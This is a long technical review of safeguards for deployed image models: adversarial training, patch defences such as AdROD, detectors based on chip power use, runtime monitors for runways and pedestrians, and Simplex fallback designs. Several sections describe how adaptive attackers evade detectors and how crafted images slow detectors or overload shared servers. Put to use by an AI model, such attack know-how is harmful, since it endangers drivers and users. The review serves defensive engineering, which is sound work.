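Adversarial training adds nothing to the running time because it changes only the model's parameters. For each training picture $x$ with the right answer $y$, the training program first looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

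The limit $\epsilon$ sets how large the change may be. For patches, the limit is on the area they cover. The search for $\delta$ usually takes several steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step search requires roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. A maker who retrains the model has to repeat this extra computation.

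The model that Wu and colleagues trained against patches on stop signs resisted those attacks slightly better than AdROD did, in a thirteenth of the running time. But it protected other objects poorly. Attacks on cars still succeeded 61.4% of the time, and rectangular patches on people succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% with no safeguard.

Adversarial training is therefore a good choice when the maker knows what an attacker would want to hide and how. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 0.562 to 0.539. Under Raff and colleagues' break-even rule, even a small loss like this can outweigh the benefit when attacks are rare.

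### Cleaning the picture first

Input cleaning tries to remove an attack before the picture reaches the model. LGS smooths areas where the colour changes sharply, because many patches look like noise. It is fast, but it removes detail that the detector needs, and it reduced accuracy the most in this comparison. When Wu and colleagues used a patch with a smooth texture, LGS raised the attack success rate from 37.5% to 41.4%.

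SAC uses a second neural network to find a patch and remove it. It reduced the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but rectangular patches still worked 63.5% of the time. On stop signs, all four attacks had the same results with SAC as with no safeguard, so it probably never found the patch. Its designers developed it mainly for square, noisy patches.

ObjectSeeker covers different parts of the picture in turn and runs the detector on each version, because one version may hide the patch and leave enough of the object visible. These repeated runs make it take nearly a hundred times as long as the detector alone. It did poorly here because the patches overlapped the objects, so covering the patch also covered part of the object.

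### Many detectors, changed for every frame

An ensemble is a group of models whose answers the product combines. A patch that fools one may not fool the rest, but ten models take about ten times as long to run as one. An attacker who has copies of all ten can also look for a patch that fools them all. Randomization makes this harder by changing the models between runs.

AdROD combines the two ideas by generating up to ten new detectors for each frame. It does this with a HyperNetwork, a neural network that turns random numbers into parameters for another network. Generating every parameter of YOLO-small would take a HyperNetwork with 635 million parameters of its own, 88 times as many as the detector has. AdROD generates only small corrections to the existing parameters. For a layer with a table of parameters $\Theta$, the new table is

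$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. If $\Theta$ has 256 rows and 256 columns, it contains 65,536 numbers. AdROD would generate a $B$ with 256 rows and 4 columns and an $A$ with 4 rows and 256 columns, which together contain only 2,048. This reduces the HyperNetwork to about 10 million parameters. That is still more than the roughly 7 million in YOLO-small, so the product has to store more than twice as many parameters as before.

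AdROD also shuffles the picture differently for each generated detector. It divides the picture into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels within each block, using the same random numbers that produced the detector. The detectors learn to process these shuffled pictures during training. The Magika defence in Gmail similarly scrambles its input, though its developers doubted that this would work for pictures. Shuffling within small blocks probably works better because it disturbs fine texture but leaves larger shapes in place.

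Both parts are necessary. Under the simple rule of accepting every object that any detector reports, corrections alone reduced attack success on stop signs from 70.5% to 61.3%, and shuffling alone to 49.8%. Together they reduced it to 19.5%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 0.562 to 0.424 because the rule also accepted every detector's false reports.

AdROD recovers most of this accuracy by using disagreements between the detectors. A patch rarely suppresses all of them equally, so a hidden object tends to get a high score from some and a low score from others. False detections on ordinary pictures tend to get more consistent scores. AdROD accepts confident detections, along with doubtful ones from the ten places where the detectors disagree most. It then adds the original detector's results on the unshuffled picture, which brings accuracy back to 0.541.

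Generating each detector takes 0.17 of the original detector's running time, preparing its shuffled picture takes 0.04 and running it takes 0.94. Running the original detector and merging the results add another 1.63 in total. Even one generated detector would bring the time per frame to about 42 milliseconds, which is too slow for 30 frames per second. Four would fit in a product that processes ten frames per second. Running all ten at 30 frames per second would require a processor about six times as fast as the one in the test.

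### Waiting until something disappears

The second version, AdROD-II, avoids most of this overhead by using the original detector until an object disappears in an implausible way. It tracks each object with a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting its next position and size from its recent movement. Objects normally shrink as they move away, or gradually pass behind something or out of view. When one disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors.

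It runs them one at a time, up to ten per frame, accepts only detections that match the object's predicted position, and stops as soon as it finds the object. If it still can't find the object after a while, it issues a warning and goes back to using only the original detector.

The three-frame wait is a compromise. In outdoor tests, attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time with a one-frame wait, 5.8% with three frames and 7.9% with five. But with the one-frame wait, nearly every momentary miss by the detector triggered the computationally heavy defence.

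Wu and colleagues report 68.7 frames per second with AdROD-II idle, faster than the 66.9 they report for the detector alone. Their multiples and frame rates agree if the detector took about 14 milliseconds per frame in those tests instead of 15. The difference is too small to affect whether a safeguard fits the budget.

During the outdoor attack, AdROD-II's total running time averaged 5.08 times the detector's own, or about 76 milliseconds per frame, which corresponds to running three or four generated detectors. Wu and colleagues consider this fast enough because another study gives 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for a car's perception system. To stay within the 33-millisecond budget, however, the product would have to skip more than half its frames while under attack.

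### Results on a road and in a simulator

In the outdoor test, the researchers attached a printed patch to a stop sign and approached it with a camera on a vehicle. Without a safeguard, the patch hid the sign in every frame taken between 8 and 4 metres away. The attack's average success rate over the approach was 2.5% with the always-on version of AdROD and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

Another test, recorded during a vehicle security challenge, was much harder. The car travelled at 20 kilometres an hour, and the camera's wide field of view made the sign look smaller. The researchers tried two versions of the patch.

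| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| AdROD, always on | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| AdROD-II | 34.5% | 34.4% |

A car can still stop in time if its detector misses the sign in a third of the frames, since a car that remembers signs needs to recognize each one only briefly. In Wu and colleagues' driving simulation, the car stopped once the detector had found the sign in three frames, at least two of them consecutive. With either version of AdROD, the car never missed a stop at speeds up to 35 kilometres an hour, but with AdROD-II it occasionally missed one at 40.

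AdROD-II missed more stops at 40 kilometres an hour when the perception system processed only five to ten frames per second, because it had too few frames to track the sign before the patch took effect. The always-on version missed none even at those rates, which is encouraging because it ran at only 5.4 frames per second on the Xavier.

AdROD does not address attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there, although Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. AdROD-II starts only when it loses track of an object, so it never starts if the patch hides the object from the moment it comes into view. Wu and colleagues suggest running the generated detectors from time to time as a precaution.

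### Detecting attacks from the model's activity

Other safeguards leave the model unchanged and try to detect attacks from its internal activity. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) recorded which neurons, the model's basic computing units, contribute most to each label on ordinary pictures. It then flagged any new picture that received a label through a set of neurons unusual for that label. The fastest version added only about 2% to the running time, but it needed specially designed hardware, so an app developer could not add it to an existing phone.

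*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects unusual activity from a chip's power use. It was tested with small image and speech models on two microcontrollers, the inexpensive chips found in sensors and household devices. Before deployment, AdvScan records the chip's power use while the model processes about 100 harmless inputs for each label. For each new input, it then measures power use during the model's last layer and compares the pattern with the recordings for the label the model gave. This requires no access to the model's parameters, which helps a manufacturer who has licensed a sealed model.

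In 318,400 tests, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. It needs a small resistor in the chip's power supply and a way to sample the voltage across it. It also needs new recordings whenever the hardware or the model changes, and possibly as the chip ages. AdvScan could suit a doorbell camera whose maker controls the circuit board, but a developer who only publishes a phone app would have difficulty using it.

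Running the check on the same chip as the model increased the time per answer from 0.96 milliseconds for the model alone to 2.6 milliseconds. The extra time would fit easily in a product that gives 30 answers a second. If a separate chip runs the check, the time depends heavily on the connection between the chips. Paul and Zuzak estimate a total of 12.6 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 over a slow one. A product that can tolerate acting briefly on a wrong answer can also use the model's answer immediately and receive any warning later.

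Two details make the results harder to interpret. AdvScan looks for a signal at 26.25 megahertz, but the chips' built-in converters take only about 5 million samples per second, too few to record that frequency directly. The accuracy may depend on the faster external converter. The statistical formula in the paper would also flag a harmless input that differed from the average by only half a standard deviation. Most harmless inputs would then cause false alarms, so Paul and Zuzak probably used a different calculation in their tests.

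*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares two representations of the same picture. One comes from inside the model. The other comes from scaling each colour value to a whole number and rounding it to a neighbouring prime, up or down according to a secret bit, so that 38, for example, becomes 37 or 41. Each representation gives the picture a position among known examples. An attack tends to shift the two positions differently, and a small classifier can detect the difference. The classifier distinguished attacked pictures from clean ones with at least 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 kinds of alteration.

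The remaining kind was blurring, at 85.7%. Customers also take blurred and tilted pictures by accident, so a product using this detector might mistake some of them for attacks. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison requires more computing than simpler detectors do, and that it suits products that need high assurance better than those that need very fast answers.

### False alarms from ordinary noise

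An attack detector that works well in clean conditions can become unreliable under ordinary disturbances. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) examines systems in which a device runs the first layers of a model and sends the intermediate results to a server. An attacker could alter those results in transit. An existing detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of untampered data over a clean connection and 30.1% over a noisy one.

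At 30 frames per second, those rates would mean about 430 false alarms an hour on a clean connection and 32,500 on a noisy one. In a separate test, noise ranging from light to severe reduced the model's own accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a maker who checked only that accuracy would have little reason to expect the detector's false alarms.

Yousefi and Debroy designed a detector that accounts for expected noise. At its best, it gave a tampered input a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 90% of the time, but in heavy noise it did little better than chance. A high score is useful evidence of an attack but a poor reason to reject individual frames automatically.

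### Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Many detectors worked against standard attacks and then failed once an attacker took them into account. Kaul and colleagues write that such attackers have routinely bypassed earlier detectors. The reason is that a detector adds one more condition for the attacker to satisfy, and the method that fools the model can often satisfy it too. Suppose $L_{\text{fool}}$ is low when the altered picture fools the model, and $D$ is the detector's suspicion score. The attacker can look for a change $\delta$ that minimizes

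$$L_{\text{fool}}(x+\delta) + \alpha\, D(x+\delta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of avoiding suspicion. The detector helps only if pictures that satisfy both conditions are rare or hard to find. A test that uses attacks prepared without $D$ cannot show whether this is so.

Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knew about AdvScan and weakened a strong alteration until AdvScan stopped flagging the picture. The model's answer was correct again by that point in all 500 attempts with each of three methods. But the attacker never looked for a different alteration that would make the power use appear normal. Someone with a copy of the model could attempt this by keeping the last layer's activity close to what ordinary pictures produce, since Paul and Zuzak found that unusual activity and unusual power use tend to occur together.

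Kaul and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the detection method and tried to make the two representations agree, but didn't know the secret bits used for rounding. Accuracy fell from about 97% to between 84% and 90%, depending on the set of pictures. A real attacker might be able to get the secret bits, depending on the product. A company can keep them on its server, but in a phone app they would be as exposed as the model itself.

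AdROD has an advantage here because it uses new random numbers for each frame, so it has no permanent secret to steal. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything except those numbers. The attacker generated a few detectors of the same kind and looked for a patch that would hide a stop sign from all of them and the original detector.

| What the attacker had | Success with 2 generated detectors | Success with 10 generated detectors |
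|---|---|---|
| Detectors AdROD had generated earlier | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| AdROD's HyperNetwork | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| Both | 24.5% | 16.9% |

An attack on an unprotected detector succeeded 72.8% of the time. Against AdROD, an attacker with only the original detector succeeded 19.5% of the time, and one who also knew the defence succeeded at most 25.7% of the time. Another attack, designed to reduce the disagreement that AdROD checks for, did no better.

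These figures may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Someone who knows about the defence can always use the simpler attack, so their best attack should succeed at least 19.5% of the time. All three attempts with ten generated detectors succeeded less often, so the search probably failed to find the best patch. A longer or better search might exceed 25.7%. The tests also used still pictures, so they did not include an attacker who tried to avoid triggering AdROD-II's tracker.

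In a fair test, the attacker has everything a real attacker could obtain and searches for pictures that defeat both the model and the safeguard. If the safeguard is random, the attacker should optimize over many random versions, because a picture that fools one may not fool the next. The researchers should check that attacks succeed more often as the attacker gains knowledge, time or freedom to change the picture. If they don't, the attack may be weak. If the safeguard includes a detector, its threshold has to stay the same during the test, because a low miss rate could otherwise come from a setting that causes too many false alarms.

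### Making the product do too much work

Attackers can also target the time budget. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make a system slow or drain its battery, sometimes without changing its answer. A conventional overload attack sends many requests, whereas a latency attack can use a single image of normal size that takes an unusual amount of computation to process.

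Attacks can slow down many object detectors because these detectors first propose a large number of boxes and then remove duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. Groundswell, one attack described in the survey, increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the time per picture from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. That exceeds the budget of 33 milliseconds, but the detector also lost 82% of the objects it had found before, which might attract attention. A subtler version took 24 milliseconds and left 64% of the objects detected. It would meet the deadline but use up about half of the time available for safeguards.

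According to the survey, four of these attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the YOLO detector in an independent evaluation. An attacker would therefore have to know the exact model a product uses, which is easier to find out when the model is included in a phone app.

Trackers can slow down more because false objects accumulate over several frames. In another attack from the survey, the average number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. AdROD-II also depends on a tracker, and Wu and colleagues tested it only with attacks that hide objects. Many false objects could make its low-overhead check much slower, particularly if a large number of them then disappeared abruptly.

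### Overloading a shared server

Some products run a small model on the device and send a picture to a larger model in the cloud only when the small one is unsure. This saves money and improves accuracy on difficult pictures. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *GateDrain* that an attacker can alter pictures to lower the small model's confidence. The device then sends more pictures to the cloud, even though the product receives no more requests than before.

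A modest increase in the number of pictures sent to a server can cause long delays if the server is already busy. Suppose devices process 1,000 pictures per second and send 8% of them to a server that can handle 100 per second. In a simple queueing model, the average response time is $1/(c-a)$ seconds, where $c$ is the server's capacity and $a$ is the number of pictures arriving per second. With 80 arriving, the average is 50 milliseconds. If an attacker controls 2% of the pictures and makes the devices send them all to the server, 98.4 arrive per second and the average rises to 625 milliseconds. Every customer who needs the server has to wait longer, including those whose pictures are unaltered.

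The *GateDrain* experiments also tested simple methods of cleaning the pictures, but attackers defeated them by adapting. Reserving server capacity for logged-in customers protects them from the delays. A strict limit on everyone else can reject legitimate requests, and the product then has to use the small model's less accurate answers.

### One picture, hundreds of number plates

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, studied products in which one model's output determines how much computation later models do. In their traffic-monitoring test system, a detector finds cars and people, then the system sends each car to a model that reads number plates and each person to one that recognizes faces. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognizing a face. They used their access to the models to alter pictures so that the detector reported many false cars, each of which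 went to the plate-reading model.

Altering a set of pictures raised the number of plate-reading requests from 6 to 9,315 and slowed the system from 0.578 pictures per second to 0.006. In a mixed test, one altered picture among 100 halved the system's speed. The researchers built the system from trained public models and altered the pictures digitally, so they did not show that a printed pattern held in front of a traffic camera would have the same effect.

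Raising the detector's confidence threshold helped little because the attack produced confident false detections. Limiting the queue's length restored the speed to between 0.291 and 0.396 pictures per second, but only by discarding about 96% of the detections. The queue cannot distinguish real cars from false ones, so in ordinary traffic it could discard real cars too, while the system seemed to the operator to be working at a reasonable speed.

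Li and colleagues recommend a separate work limit for each route through the system. Limiting the number of plates read from each picture, for example to 20, would also help. This would stop an altered picture from using time meant for hundreds of others, though the system would miss some cars in a very crowded scene.

The limit has to come before the expensive step. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives the example of a common YOLO setting that limits the final number of detected objects to 300. This reduces the work for a tracker that receives those objects, but it doesn't speed up the removal of duplicate boxes, because the detector removes them before applying the limit.

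AdROD-II never generates more than ten detectors for a frame, which limits how much an attack can slow it down. An attacker who makes an object disappear and keeps it hidden could still force it to run all ten, which takes about 196 milliseconds per frame. A maker who needs an answer within 100 milliseconds could lower the limit to four detectors, which would take about 88 milliseconds. The attack would then succeed more often, so the car would also need a fallback, such as slowing down, for objects that stay missing.

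## How can running software notice that its model is wrong?

A car can slow down for a lost stop sign only if its software detects the loss. AdROD-II does this for signs that vanish abruptly, but most errors come from causes other than attacks, such as glare, an odd angle or an unfamiliar scene. A runtime monitor has to catch these errors without knowing the right answer, since the product relies on the model to provide it.

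### Why the model's own confidence is a weak alarm

The cheapest monitor reads the model's confidence score and raises an alarm when it is low. In a classifier, this score usually comes from the softmax function, which turns the model's raw totals $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model that can only label pictures as cat or dog receives a picture of a frog, and its totals are 4 for dog and 1 for cat. Softmax converts these totals into scores, giving dog 0.95. The scores have to add up to 1, so they cannot both be low.

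A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it gives a score of 0.8. Models may not be calibrated even for familiar objects. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for six image classifiers. The older ones became extremely overconfident on distorted pictures, while the three newer ones were underconfident on ordinary pictures. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average, mostly because it was underconfident.

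A maker can correct this without retraining by dividing all the raw totals by one number, chosen using labelled pictures. This reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points, but at the highest level of distortion it widened the gap for another new model, EVA, by 3.4 points. A team that corrects its scores on clean test pictures may therefore make them less reliable on badly distorted ones, where it most needs an alarm.

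*TRIM* (2026) points out a further problem with object detectors. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it may produce no detection there, so the software has no score to check.

### Conditions, familiarity and plausibility

A monitor can instead check whether the product is operating in the conditions its makers planned for, called the operational design domain. These might include daylight, a maximum speed and a range of camera angles. The monitor usually applies fixed rules to data from other sensors, which engineers can verify like any other program. But the model can still make mistakes when every condition is met.

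Another approach is out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether the input resembles the training data. It is hard to decide how different an input must be before the software should reject it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test pictures in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture would, at the first step, discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

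They also simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar picture and accepted every familiar one. In most tests with kinds of object the model had never learned, more than 7% of the model's errors still got through, because it also made mistakes on familiar pictures. The perfect detector did even worse when the unfamiliar pictures were distorted or adversarial. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that many real detectors measure the model's uncertainty, or a distance in its internal representation, rather than unfamiliarity, and a familiar but ambiguous picture can score high on either measure. Larger models and more training data did not solve the problem.

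Guérin and colleagues recommend judging every monitor, however it works, by how many of the model's errors it catches. That seems right for a product, since customers don't care whether a misread picture was unusual.

A third approach is to check whether the output is plausible. For example, a pedestrian cannot be ten metres tall or disappear from the middle of an empty road between two frames. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) tested checks of this kind on SAM 3, a model that follows objects through a video and can report high confidence while following the wrong one. For the same number of alarms, a monitor that checked for consistency with the original target and accumulated evidence over several frames found more failures than one that used confidence alone. A maker can also compare the output with data from a second sensor, but *LFA*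 (2026) notes that this requires the product to have one.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It groups monitors into three categories. Operational design domain monitors check the operating conditions. Out-of-distribution monitors check the input against the training data, without using the model. Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs of error in the model's internal activity or output, so this category includes the plausibility checks described above.

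The model was a small version of the YOLO detector. The researchers trained it on synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, after removing the 36% that fell outside the landing conditions they had specified. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as wrong if the model missed the runway, reported a false one, or placed the outline too inaccurately.

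They built one simple monitor of each kind:

- The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted range. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees. It could not check the weather, because the data set did not record it.
- The familiarity monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are). It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
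- The activity monitor recorded the values in the model's last layer for correct detections during training, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. It rejected a detection whose values fell outside every box.

Without a monitor, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all the images. The last column shows the errors caught as a share of that 20.2%.

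| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Total rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% |

Catching nearly half the errors is only a little better than chance, because rejecting a random 40.8% of the images would catch about 40.8% of the errors. On their own, the conditions and familiarity monitors barely beat random rejection. Only the activity monitor was clearly better, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting about 11% of the images.

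Researchers often judge a system that may decline to answer by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and by the error rate of those answers (*TrustAgent-RFF*, 2026). With all three monitors, the runway detector answered 59.2% of the images and was wrong on 17.7% of those. The monitors discarded about two-fifths of the answers to reduce the error rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The familiarity monitor was more useful on artificially distorted images, though its results varied widely. With light random noise, it caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images, including 67.9% that the model had got right. With a medium "frosted" blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of the images, but the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of the images. The blur probably left the four measured properties within their usual ranges. The activity monitor never caught more than about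 a third of the errors on distorted images.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for rare distortions, but they conclude that all three kinds of monitor reject too many good answers for safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better ones may do well. They also judged each image separately, although a real landing produces many images of the same runway.

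A monitor can do better if it learns from the model's mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trained a monitor on pictures labelled by whether a detector had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and flags the picture when the two are inconsistent. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard test set, but 84.5% of those in the pictures the monitor accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Three generic out-of-distribution methods raised the figure only to about 65%.

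The monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, crafts, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found 34.2% of people in the pictures this monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in those accepted by the best generic method. The monitor has to run DINO on every picture, which may be too slow for a product that has 33 milliseconds to process each frame.

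### Turning a safety rule into a monitor

Yang and Wang, who counted a pedestrian detector's silent failures in a driving simulator, also built a monitor to catch them. Their system, FAME, generates monitors from written safety rules. An engineer states a requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time, for example

$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \wedge \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

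Here $G$ means "always" and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

The driving test used the related rule that confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A monitor can check this by storing whether each recent frame passed and counting the passes. If it stores results for 20 frames, at least 18 must pass, so a third failure raises the alarm. The check used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector, and under one megabyte of memory. It needs only the detector's output, so it would also work with a model that the maker has licensed and cannot inspect.

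FAME flagged 29 of the 31 silent failures in the difficult scenes (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenes. With so few scenes, the true detection rate for scenes like these could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%, and Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

The 93.5% also covers only violations of the rule that the monitor checked. The test would not count a dangerous mistake outside that rule as a failure, or as a miss by the monitor. A monitor that reads only the detector's output also can't apply the rule to a pedestrian the detector never reported. It caught the pedestrian who vanished in the glare because the detector had already found that person.

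FAME missed the two runs in which the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it has the pedestrians' true positions, but a car on the road would need a second sensor or model to locate them.

They report false alarms only for the ordinary scenes, not for the 69 difficult ones that the detector handled correctly. A monitor that reacts to brief drops in confidence might well raise false alarms in those difficult scenes. They measured alarms rather than accidents avoided, because they did not test what the car should do after an alarm.

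### A simple component that can overrule the model

In a Simplex design, engineers decide in advance what happens after an alarm. They pair a capable component that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that they can verify. The simple component takes control when the system gets close to an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the idea for control systems, which regulate how machines behave.

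*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version for cars, called Perception Simplex. A learned model drives the car, while a conventional program groups measurements from lidar, a laser range sensor, into solid objects. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If $k$ were 0.02 and $b$ were 0.3 metres, for example, it would be certain to detect anything at least 1.3 metres tall at 50 metres. If the model misses such an obstacle, the program brings the car to a full stop. Engineers can use this formula to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

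This works because a solid object in a car's path is dangerous whatever it is, so the safety program doesn't have to recognize it. Many products have no equivalent simple check. A blurring filter, for example, cannot use this design because no simple program can detect whether a picture contains nudity.

Perception Simplex also brakes too often. Its safety program doesn't use lane information, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

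### Letting the safety program use the model

Synergistic Simplex reduces unnecessary stops by passing information both ways between the model and the safety program. When the model proposes an unsafe action, the safety program sends it the constraint that the action would break and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the same check and brakes otherwise, so the guarantee still holds.

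The safety program also receives the model's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Designers normally forbid a safety program from using the model's output, because an error in the model could then cause an error in the program meant to correct it.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the borrowed output is independent of the function that the safety program protects, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection qualifies because the model's obstacle detector doesn't use it, but a preprocessing step that supplies the obstacle detector doesn't, since one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and its backup.

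The guarantee is that the car will not hit an obstacle because the model's obstacle detector missed it. It holds only if:

- the obstacle is stationary or moving away, and tall enough for the lidar program to detect;
- the car is below the calculated maximum speed;
- the sensors and brakes work;
- the model's lane estimate is correct.

The first condition excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues argue that the last one costs nothing, because a car that misjudges its lane is already unsafe. But it does matter when both functions fail together. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error makes the car's final driving decision unsafe, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does so if nothing corrects it, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety program. If the model gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the chance of an unsafe decision is

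| Design | Chance of an unsafe decision | If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are all 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ | 75% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ | 62.5% |

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail at once. The proof requires only that neither function feeds into the other, so their failures can still be related. In the test, a single learned system, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain could plausibly affect both.

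The researchers tested the lane information in a simulator, running each design ten times in each situation. They made the model miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

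The lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops, but completed routes took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints on its plans, so the researchers tested the requests for a new plan with another driving program and simulator. In those tests, the car avoided an emergency stop and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested the lane information and the requests together in one system.

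### What the product can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the product has a better option than using the model's output. Each of the usual fallbacks is unavailable in some products.

| Fallback | Example | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A photo library leaves a picture untagged | The product has to act one way or the other |
| Ask again | An app requests another photo, or a camera waits for the next frame | The cause persists, or there is no time for another try |
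| Use a simpler rule | A lidar program brakes for any solid obstacle | No simple rule can do the job |
| Hand over to a person | A reviewer checks the picture, or a driver takes the wheel | Nobody is ready in time, or privacy rules out a reviewer |
| Stop safely | A robot arm halts | Stopping is dangerous or impossible, as for an aircraft in flight |

Even when its model abstains from classifying an incoming picture, a messaging app has to show the picture either blurred or clear, so the app's maker must choose a default for these cases. Blurring is the natural choice because the recipient can undo it with a tap.

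Asking for a new input works well for a shaky photo but poorly for a camera facing a low sun, because the next frame will have the same glare. It is also risky when the person supplying the input wants to deceive the model. For example, a fraudster can keep trying to pass an identity check that doesn't limit retries.

A product can also continue with reduced service. Yang and Wang give the example of a car that slows down, keeps more distance from the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver to take over. For systems that have to keep running, they suggest switching to a second model or, more robustly, to a simple controller that uses no AI. A second model helps less if it was trained on similar data, because it may make the same mistake.

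The choice of fallback also determines how many false alarms a product can tolerate. An unnecessary blur is a minor nuisance, but sudden braking on a clear motorway can cause a crash. With all three runway monitors, few landings would succeed if a single rejected image ended the approach. A product could wait for several alarms in a row, as AdROD-II waits for three missing frames, but it would then respond later to a real failure.

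### After release, when the right answers come late or never

Runtime monitors check individual inputs, but a maker also needs to know whether the product is getting worse across all its customers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications on this subject, 36 of them informal sources such as company blogs, tool documentation and unpublished papers. The most direct method is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, but those may arrive late or not at all. A hospital may wait weeks for the biopsy that confirms or refutes a model's reading of a scan, and users don't routinely tell a photo app that it labelled a picture wrongly.

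Nearly half of the publications describe monitoring that works without knowing the correct answers. The most common method is to look for drift, a change in the inputs. One measure of drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 20% of the training pictures but 45% of this week's pictures are darker than a certain level, the statistic is at least 0.25. Such a change is a reason for the maker to investigate, but it doesn't show that the answers have become worse. The brightened pictures that Guérin and colleagues used had clearly changed, yet the classifier still got four in five right at the first step of brightening.

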